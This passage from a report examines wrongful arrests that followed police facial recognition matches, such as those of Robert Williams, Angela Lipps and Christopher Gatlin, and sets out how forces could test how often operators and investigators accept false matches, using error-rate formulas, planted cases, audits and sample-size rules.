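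In that case, the photographs did show the man police arrested. A test that asks operators only whether two pictures show the same person would have counted the match as correct. To avoid the arrest, an investigator would have needed to ask who sent the pictures and where that person got them.

### Where each mistake could have been caught

These are the main checks that police relied on and the facts that could have led them to reconsider:

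| Case | What police relied on besides the match | What could have raised doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | A witness's pick from a line-up | His journey home from work |
| Porcha Woodruff | The victim's pick from a line-up | Her pregnancy |
| Alvi Choudhury | Officers' comparison of the faces | The apparent difference in age |
| Kimberlee Williams | Detectives' comparison of the faces | Her lack of any ties to Maryland |
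| Jalil Richardson | Accounts differ; possibly a line-up | Whether he had been in Florida |
| Shaun Thompson | The alert, despite officers' doubts | His identity documents and his brother's record |

Police could have avoided some mistakes by not searching at all. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police in St Louis searched with a blurry picture of a man wearing a hood and a medical mask. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports that the system's manual warned that it needed high-quality images. Gatlin says Amazon developed the software, and Amazon says its terms prohibit police from using its face comparison feature in criminal investigations.

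In Gatlin's case, the line-up was worse than no check. The victim had a brain injury and had repeatedly told police he could not remember his attackers. Body camera footage shows he first favoured another man, and chose Gatlin only after an officer encouraged him to consider features such as complexion and clothing. A judge later barred prosecutors from using the identification because officers had not followed accepted procedure.

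The arrest of Angela Lipps shows more directly how much depends on the investigator. In 2025, police were looking for a woman who had used stolen identities to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. A search using the photograph on a forged identity card matched Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which summarises a Fox News report on her lawsuit, West Fargo police reviewed the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo police, however, obtained a warrant for her arrest.

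Two departments therefore had the same match, and only one acted on it. Their other evidence may have differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the city of Fargo acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026, which supports the main point of the complaint. Lipps spent more than five months in jail and says she lost her home and car.

Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* adds that, according to the complaint, Lipps did not look like the woman in the surveillance video. She has a neck tattoo, and the woman in the video did not. A detective who compared Lipps with the video instead of relying on the card might have rejected the match without making any inquiries in Tennessee.

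Officers have a last chance to catch a mistake when they meet the person. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed an officer a valid driving licence in his own name. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the officer suggested that an employee of the state licensing department might have conspired to give Killinger a false identity. A detective later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger.

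This case fits the definition of automation bias better than most others, because the officer had good contrary evidence and found a reason to discount it. Thompson's identity documents also did not end his stop immediately, but the officers in his case had doubted the match.

### Operator error and failure to investigate

An operator can accept the wrong face, and an investigator can then act on that decision without looking for independent evidence. Different people made these two mistakes in Robert Williams's case, whereas in Choudhury's the same officers seem to have judged the faces and decided they needed no more evidence. The supermarket manager's case may have involved no operator error.

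Eurasia Review proposes a test that helps to separate the two failures, which is to consider what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the offence without the software's suggestion. Based on the available accounts, there would be none in any of the five arrests. The line-up picks and the officers' own comparisons would also have to be excluded, because both followed from the match.

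Thompson's case was different because police already had a warrant for his brother's arrest. They needed to find out whether the man in front of them was the brother, and didn't need more evidence about the offence.

Police who supply the technology often blame the investigators. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the face database that Jacksonville uses, says results are "never 'matches'", that they require independent investigation, and that failing to investigate reflects "a people problem". This is true of most of these cases, but it doesn't excuse poor searches. Better operators might have prevented the arrests of Robert Williams and Choudhury, and would also have spared investigators the work of clearing them.

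The cases can't show whether operator error or failed investigation is more common. Whenever a false match leads to a wrongful arrest, the investigation has also failed, because a sound one would have prevented the arrest. If an operator accepts a wrong face and a detective then rules the person out, nobody sues, so the operator's mistake doesn't appear among the cases. The cases show that corroboration can be the last safeguard, but not how often it works.

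American courts are starting to treat an arrest without corroboration as a possible constitutional violation, not just a breach of police policy. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

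The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the detective is liable. It may also offer less protection than it appears to, because police often have something besides the match, such as a line-up pick or an officer's comparison of the faces. Courts will have to decide whether those count as corroboration.

### How many wrongful arrests are known

Published totals of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. In April, the ACLU of Maryland called Kimberlee Williams the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the total at over a dozen. Attack of the Fanboy reports that Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knew of at least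 16 by late September.

The Federation's total of "at least nine" is a minimum, so it does not contradict the ACLU's total of fourteen. The Federation probably relied on an older list or a narrower definition. Williams was arrested in 2021, and if hers was the fourteenth case, it explains only one of the five additional arrests. The difference does not mean that police wrongly arrested five more people within a month.

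Argueta and colleagues list nine people whom witnesses wrongly picked from line-ups. The Federation also counted nine people, but the two groups differ. Argueta and colleagues' list includes Richardson, who was arrested three months after the Federation's count, and omits Kimberlee Williams, whom detectives identified without a line-up.

The ACLU of Maryland's count of 14 is now too low. Kentucky was not among the nine states where it said police had made or caused such arrests, so the count almost certainly left out Osorio. Adding him and Richardson makes 16, the same as Garvie's figure, although her list may contain different people. The supermarket manager would be a seventeenth only if the count included people arrested after a correct match. The ACLU's definition would exclude him because it requires an erroneous facial recognition result.

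These totals also leave out Britain. Besides Choudhury, Big Brother Watch mentions a roofer in Harlesden, north-west London, whose case went to court. Thompson's case would not count as an arrest in either country.

### Why the cases give no error rate

The known cases are not enough to calculate how often facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, because they give neither the total number of wrongful arrests nor the number of searches, or of arrests that followed a search.

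Counts of wrongful arrests include only those that somebody discovered. The case against Gatlin began to fail when his lawyer obtained the body camera recording of the line-up. Williams learned only later that police had relied on facial recognition, according to the ACLU of Georgia. In Reno, court records show that the detective who found that Killinger's arrest was wrong had orders not to write a report saying so. ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler claims that some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of the technology. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail, or never finds out why police came to the door, will probably not appear in any count.

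The number of undiscovered cases could be small or very large. The ACLU's fourteen cases would imply a total of 28 wrongful arrests if half come to light, or 700 if one in 50 does. The cases give no reason to prefer either figure.

The number of searches is often unknown as well. The search that led police to Kimberlee Williams may not appear in any police log, because a stranger on an email list ran it. The Federation reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests resulting from facial recognition in their first five years of using it. Dividing the ACLU's fourteen by that number would be meaningless, because it would compare wrongful arrests nationwide with all facial recognition arrests in one city, over different periods.

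The cases also do not measure racial bias. Most of the people in the Federation's count are Black, which could reflect more false matches, more searches for Black suspects, more photographs of Black people in police databases, or a combination of these. Separating the causes would require records of all the searches.

Live deployments come closer to giving a rate, because the system counts faces and alerts. Between 1 January and 10 September 2024, which includes Thompson's stop, the Met recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false, according to Holgate and Farbey. In July, the force raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64. None of the 453 alerts between 11 September and the end of the year was recorded as false. If 2.1% of alerts had still been false, the chance of this would have been less than one in 10,000, assuming independent alerts, so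 the fall was almost certainly not luck. But a count of false alerts doesn't show whether officers doubted the match or how they treated the person.

The known cases may also make these mistakes look easier to catch than they usually are. Lipps and Kimberlee Williams were hundreds of miles from the crimes, and Woodruff was visibly pregnant. An innocent person who lives near the scene, was home alone at the time and looks like the suspect would find it much harder to convince a detective, a court or a journalist that the match was wrong.

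## What a human-machine interaction test should measure

A police force can't work out an error rate from known wrongful arrests, so a force that wants one has to measure it. A test can count how often the software produces a false match, how often an operator accepts it and how often an officer then acts on it. The force can multiply the results to estimate how many wrongful stops to expect.

### From searches to wrongful stops

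Let N₀ be the number of searches of people who are not on the watchlist. In a live deployment, each passer-by counts as one search. As before, F is the share of wrong matches that operators accept and H is the share of right matches they accept. Let p be the chance that an officer acts on an accepted match that is wrong, and q the chance that an officer acts on one that is right. Then:

expected wrongful interventions = N₀ × false positive identification rate × F × p

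If there are also N₁ searches of people who are on the list, then:

expected wanted people missed = N₁ × (1 − true positive identification rate × H × q)

The second formula subtracts the people whom the software finds, the operator accepts and an officer reaches. Police miss everyone else.

In the Oxford Street example given earlier, N₀ multiplied by the false positive identification rate is about 4.2 false alerts a day. Suppose operators accepted 21% of these, as Edakoth's volunteers did with the hardest pairs, and officers reached 85% of the people they tried to stop, as in the London trials. The expected number of wrongful stops would be 4.2 × 0.21 × 0.85, or about 0.75 a day. If the software found 89% of wanted people and operators accepted 67% of correct matches, police would stop 0.89 × 0.67 × 0.85, or 51%, of the wanted people.

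No force should rely on these answers, because the numbers behind them come from a laboratory's replay of recorded video, untrained volunteers with passport-style pictures, and a police trial that ended in 2019. Multiplying the factors works only if testers measure each one on the cases that the earlier stages let through. For example, a higher threshold leaves operators with closer lookalikes, which raises F. A long run of correct alerts can make operators more willing to accept the next one, and officers who trust their operators may be quicker to stop someone.

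The Scottish figures show how much an error rate can change with the conditions. White and colleagues' participants made mistakes on about half of their candidate lists, often by picking a stranger. Scottish operators' 4,006 searches produced only 81 leads, but would have produced about 400 if the operators had picked a wrong face in even one search in ten. Real operators seldom see the right person on a list and seem to reject candidates far more readily than the participants did.

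The formulas also need extra terms for some police practices. In Romford, officers acted on matches that operators had rejected, so a test there would have needed to add the rejected false matches multiplied by the chance that an officer acted on them. In a retrospective search, an operator can pick a stranger even when the right person is on the candidate list, so searches for people who are in the database can also lead to wrongful arrests. If the system always returns a fixed number of faces, its false positive identification rate is 100%, so only the operator and the investigator can prevent a mistake.

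### Stricter thresholds and harder matches

The October 2026 results from Edakoth and colleagues can be used to estimate how many false matches would get past both the software and the reviewers. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 gives 1,000 false matches, and one with a rate of one in 10,000 gives 100, so the loosest band, between these two thresholds, contains 900. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of false matches in this band, so they would accept about 77. The strictest band contains nine false matches, and reviewers accepted 21% in that band, so they would accept about two.

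A force chooses a threshold, not a band, so its operators would also see every false match with a higher score. Adding up the bands gives these totals per million comparisons:

| Software's false match rate | False matches | Accepted by reviewers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 | 9% |
| One in 10,000 | 100 | about 12 | 12% |
| One in 100,000 | 10 | 2 to 3 | 21% to 29% |

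The ranges in the last row allow for one false match that scores above the strictest band. Nobody in the experiment judged such a match, so the chance of accepting it could be anywhere from 21% to 100%.

Stricter thresholds make each remaining false match harder for reviewers to catch, but reviewers accept far fewer false matches in total. That total should keep falling at thresholds stricter than those in the experiment, because each further step cuts the number of false matches to a tenth, while the share that reviewers accept can rise at most fivefold, from 21% to 100%.

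These totals are probably too high, because the researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band. But good photographs and the absence of a verdict probably made the reviewers' task easier than police work. The experiment did not cover candidate lists.

More importantly, live police systems operate well outside the range tested. Checking 100 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 faces takes a million comparisons. Even the strictest threshold in the table would produce about ten false alerts from these, which no deployment could handle. So F at real police settings is still unknown.

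Human operators also reject some correct matches. If the Met's operators had behaved like these volunteers in 2024–25, they would have stopped eight or nine of the ten false alerts, but would also have rejected about 590 of the roughly 1,800 correct ones. The Met's operators clearly rejected far fewer. But because nearly all alerts are correct, rejecting even 1% of the correct ones would mean missing about 18 people. A force can't decide how cautious its operators should be until it knows how often they accept false alerts and how often they reject correct ones.

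### What to record

A test should record at least the following:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| False acceptances and false rejections, by demographic group | Operators judge matches for which testers know the right answer |
| People with software, people alone and software alone | Operators judge comparable sets of faces with and without the software's verdict |
| Effect of displayed scores | Testers show scores to some operators, chosen at random, and hide them from others |
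| Time per decision | The system logs the time from the alert to the operator's decision |
| Action taken | Officers record each stop, inquiry or arrest, and each match they did not act on |
| Corroboration sought | Investigators record what other evidence they looked for, and when |
| Outcome | Police record whether they had the right person, the wrong person or no confirmation |

Current British guidance covers only part of this. In *Key performance metrics* (2022), the College of Policing asks forces to measure a live system's true recognition rate, its false alert rate and the time it takes to produce an alert, but not how often operators are wrong. The College notes that acting on an alert takes longer than producing one, because the operator has to assess it and pass it on. If the software takes most of the available time, the operator has to rush, so a test should record the two times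 separately.

Testers need many wrong matches to compare how often operators accept them for different demographic groups. Suppose operators accept 10% of wrong matches for one group and 20% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, testers would need about 200 wrong matches from each group. At ten false alerts a year, the Met would need about 40 years to collect 400. A force can therefore detect only the most extreme operator bias from its operational records, and has to create test cases if it wants to detect smaller differences sooner.

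Operators also need a way to express doubt. ISO/IEC's technical report *Evaluation of examiner assisted biometric applications* (2015) suggests five answers: match, suspected match, suspected non-match, non-match and no opinion. The two "suspected" answers can keep a correct match under consideration until someone finds more evidence. They also take longer to resolve, and a "suspected match" may influence whoever reviews the case next. Testers should therefore record what happens to doubtful matches instead of forcing each one into "same" or "different".

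The test should record how far down a candidate list the operator looks, because one system may be better for operators who check three faces and another for those who check ten. Suman (2010), in *Evaluating Examiner/Operator-Led Biometric Applications*, a presentation from Britain's former National Policing Improvement Agency, proposes reporting two figures together. *Reliability* is the share of correct matches that appear within a list of a given length, and *selectivity* is the average number of candidates an operator compares per search.

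To measure corroboration, testers could give investigators a realistic case file that includes a match and let them request more evidence before they decide whether to make an arrest. Some files should contain a correct match to an innocent person, as when a criminal sends someone else's photograph. An investigator who never asks where the photograph came from would fail the test.

### When a second operator helps

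As calculated earlier, requiring two operators to agree cuts the share of wrong matches accepted from 21% to about 4.4%, but only if their errors are independent. If they make exactly the same errors, the share stays at 21%.

Putting the two operators in separate rooms does not make their errors independent. Suppose half of the wrong matches are close lookalikes, of which each operator accepts 40%, and the other half are poor likenesses, of which each accepts 2%. Each operator then accepts 21% of all wrong matches. But 16% of the close lookalikes and almost none of the poor likenesses get past both operators. That comes to 8% of all wrong matches, nearly twice the 4.4% expected if their errors were independent.

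Testers can measure how much knowing the first decision affects the second operator by having pairs of operators judge the same wrong matches and showing the first decision to a randomly chosen half of the second operators. They would then compare the share of wrong matches that both operators accept with the 4.4%, or whatever share would be expected if their decisions were independent.

They should do the same with correct matches. Both operators would accept only 45% of these if their errors were independent, but 67% if their errors coincided. A second operator who gives innocent people more protection therefore also makes the check miss more wanted people.

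### Laboratory simulations and staged exercises

In a laboratory simulation, operators judge stored pictures of people whose identities the testers know. White and colleagues, for example, used passport photographs. A simulation puts nobody at risk of a wrongful stop and lets every operator judge the same faces.

The main weakness of the test by White and colleagues is its lack of realism. They put the right person on half of their lists because they had limited time, although they knew such matches are very rare in practice. If only 2% of lists contained the right person, an operator would have to judge 5,000 lists to see 100 right matches, which would take 25 hours at 18 seconds each. Testers could spread these lists over many operators, or run one test with a realistic mix and another with extra right matches. A short test also misses the trust or distrust that, according to ISO/IEC, examiners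 develop as they get used to a system.

In most simulations, participants only decide whether two faces match. But in an online experiment designed at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, they play a guard at a company entrance, who can let a person in or ask for an identity card. Police tests should also let participants ask for more information, because a good officer with a doubtful match will often need it before deciding.

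A staged exercise uses real cameras, operators and streets. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic science body, recommends sending watchlisted volunteers past the cameras, as British police sometimes do with their own staff. This can measure how often operators wrongly reject a correct match, as well as how often the software misses a volunteer.

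False alerts are harder to stage. OSAC considers it almost impracticable to measure a false positive identification rate with volunteers alone, because thousands or tens of thousands of people would have to pass before good software made enough mistakes. But testers can measure F without a crowd that size if they have false alerts from another source. The National Physical Laboratory's replay of recorded video, for example, produced about 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45. With the volunteers' consent, testers could show those alerts to operators and count how many the operators accept. False alerts at that threshold would generally be easier to reject than those at a stricter threshold, so testers would need to report the two kinds separately.

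Staged stops also let testers watch what the engaging officer does. Only volunteers who have agreed to a stop should take part, and someone has to be ready to end it. Officers who expect a volunteer may be unusually polite, so a staged stop is a better test of whether they check the person's identity than of how they treat a stranger.

### Test cases inserted into live work

Testers can avoid this problem by mixing known cases into an operator's normal work. ISO/IEC reports that system owners sometimes plant matches to keep examiners alert and test them. Operators should know that this happens but not which cases are planted.

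A planted false alert must never lead officers to stop a passer-by. In London, operators sometimes radioed a description before they had finished comparing the faces, so a warning given after the operator's decision could come too late. The test system would have to block the message to officers, or the planted alert would have to flag a volunteer instead of a passer-by. Retrospective searches are safer to test this way because a supervisor can withdraw the planted case before it reaches an investigator.

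Too many planted cases would also change the behaviour that testers want to measure. In the Met's figures, about one alert in 180 was false. Adding one planted false alert for every 50 real alerts would raise this to about one in 40, and operators who noticed might become more suspicious. Planting fewer cases preserves normal behaviour, but the test takes longer to give a useful result. ISO/IEC suggests estimating how common real matches are and asking examiners for their own estimates, which would help testers notice such a change.

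### Randomised changes to the interface

A randomised test gives better evidence than interviews or records of whether a displayed score influences operators. *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), a white paper from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes three such tests for police line-ups. The first randomly varies whether people are told that software chose the candidates. The second shuffles the confidence scores to see whether people respond to them. The third sets aside a random share of decisions for people to make without the software.

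HAI would count it as evidence of over-reliance if disclosure made people more willing to accept a match. This goes too far, because people may have good reason to trust accurate software. A randomised change can show that people rely on the verdict, but testers need to know the right answers to say that people rely on it too much.

Shuffling scores in a real investigation would give an officer false information about a possible suspect, so this should be done only in simulations or planted cases. Hiding scores from randomly chosen operators is less risky. The timing of alerts should also be tested. OSAC notes that some live systems send an alert for the first picture that passes the threshold, while others wait for a better one. Waiting gives the operator a clearer picture of the face but leaves less time before the person walks away, and only an experiment can show whether the clearer picture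 or the extra time matters more.

HAI also considers larger field experiments that would compare real identifications made with and without the software. It cites an American trial that gave a computer model's crime predictions to randomly chosen police districts and found no statistically significant reduction in crime. Facial recognition would be harder to evaluate, because arrests and convictions don't reliably show whether an identification was correct. Convictions could rise simply because officers and courts trusted the software too much. HAI therefore recommends measuring the immediate decision, such as whether a person accepts a match, while acknowledging that this won't reveal every effect on policing.

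### Auditing past decisions

An audit is the most realistic design because it covers real operators, suspects and consequences, and it can follow a case from the search to the courtroom. It is also the best way to find out whether investigators sought corroboration. It doesn't change what happens to anybody, though auditors still have to protect the personal data in the files.

Police rarely check the identity of anyone whose match an operator rejected. An audit can therefore estimate what share of *accepted* matches were wrong, but not F or H, which also require knowing whether rejected matches were correct. OSAC recommends recording a match as unconfirmed if an operator accepts it but nobody confirms the person's identity. Counting all such matches as correct, or leaving them out, could make a system look better than it is.

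ISO/IEC also warns against using the process under test to decide the correct answers, as forces do when they treat the operator's verdict as correct. Auditors could instead ask specialist examiners to judge a random sample of accepted and rejected matches without seeing the original decisions. Because specialists also make mistakes, auditors should add some pairs whose identities they already know.

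Missing records limit this design more than any other. In its summary of the 2026 inspection, Big Brother Watch warns that people could become suspects in retrospective searches without a documented reason. Without one, an auditor can't tell whether the operator judged carefully or barely looked.

### How many cases are enough

A test with no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If a share r of alerts is wrong, the chance that n independent alerts are all correct is (1 − r)^n. It falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Essex reported no errors in 173 alerts, so the true rate could be as high as 3/173, or about 1.7%.

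A smaller number of alerts is weaker evidence of a low error rate. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026) reports that Greater Manchester Police had 34 alerts and no misidentifications at a two-day carnival in August. By the same rule, up to about 9% of such alerts could be wrong. To show that fewer than one alert in 1,000 is wrong, a force would need about 3,000 alerts without an error, which would take about 380 deployments at Essex's pace of 173 alerts in 22 deployments. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a wrong alert.

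A test in which the software returns no wrong matches can't measure F, because operators have none to reject. Testers have to apply the rule separately to the wrong matches that operators judge. An operator who correctly rejects all of 30 wrong matches could still have a false acceptance rate of about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 wrong matches without a mistake. These should be 300 different pairs of faces, because showing three pairs to 100 operators mainly measures how hard those three pairs are.

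### Existing protocols

Testers can start from the ISO/IEC technical report, which sets out separate error tables for the software and the examiner and explains how the examiner's decisions raise or lower the errors of the whole system. Edakoth and colleagues overlook this report when they write that biometric testing standards do not consider the combined performance of people and algorithms. The report's table for candidate lists has no separate entry for an examiner who picks a stranger when the right person is also on the list, so a police test would need to add one.

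The report's more serious gap for police use is that it covers expert examiners and explicitly excludes non-expert operators, which would leave out many of the officers who check live alerts. It also raises points for testers to consider without recommending a particular test. OSAC says agencies should measure both the software and the human decision, but gives formulas only for the software's error rates.

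The Policing Project wants a federal agency such as NIST to develop a protocol for operational tests. Until then, it says, states that allow police facial recognition should appoint experts to write one or require agencies to hire independent testers. *Federal law enforcement must now conduct transparent standardized AI field testing*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, proposes federal grants for independent field tests of police AI and a common checklist for judging applications.

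### Cost, changed behaviour and unfair comparisons

Some of the most useful tests are quick and cheap, although police forces may object to the cost of testing. Suman lists the practical limits, including how many operators a force can spare from their daily work and how long they take over each search. White and colleagues' students judged 300 candidate lists in about 50 minutes, and an operator who took 18 seconds over each match could judge 400 in two hours. Preparing realistic pictures and staging exercises costs more, so the Policing Project suggests that a state or national body run the expensive scenario tests once for many forces. Each force would still have to test its own operators and repeat the test after a major software update, because new software may produce different lookalikes.

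Operators may also behave differently when they know they are being tested, as Suman acknowledges. Most people would probably take more care, so a poor result in an announced test is stronger evidence than a good one. But an operator who is afraid of accepting a wrong match may reject more matches, both right and wrong, which would improve F and worsen H. Comparing both rates in announced tests with those from inserted cases would show whether behaviour had changed and in which direction.

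Comparing forces can be unfair even if they use identical software. HAI explains that two neighbouring police departments could get very different results from the same system and pictures because their staff use it differently. It cites a sheriff's office that said it used no confidence threshold, although Amazon recommended 99% for police use of its software. Forces also search for different people in different crowds and report their errors in different ways. Greater Manchester Police, for example, reports one misidentification in more than a million scans, which can't be compared with another force's errors per alert.

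Live results can't separate these causes because, as Suman points out, a difference in performance in an operational test could come from the operator or the system. To separate them, operators from every force could judge one common set of matches, and each force could run a second test with its own software, pictures and threshold. Differences on the common set would come from the operators and their training. If a force did well on that set but badly on its own matches, it should look first at its pictures and threshold.
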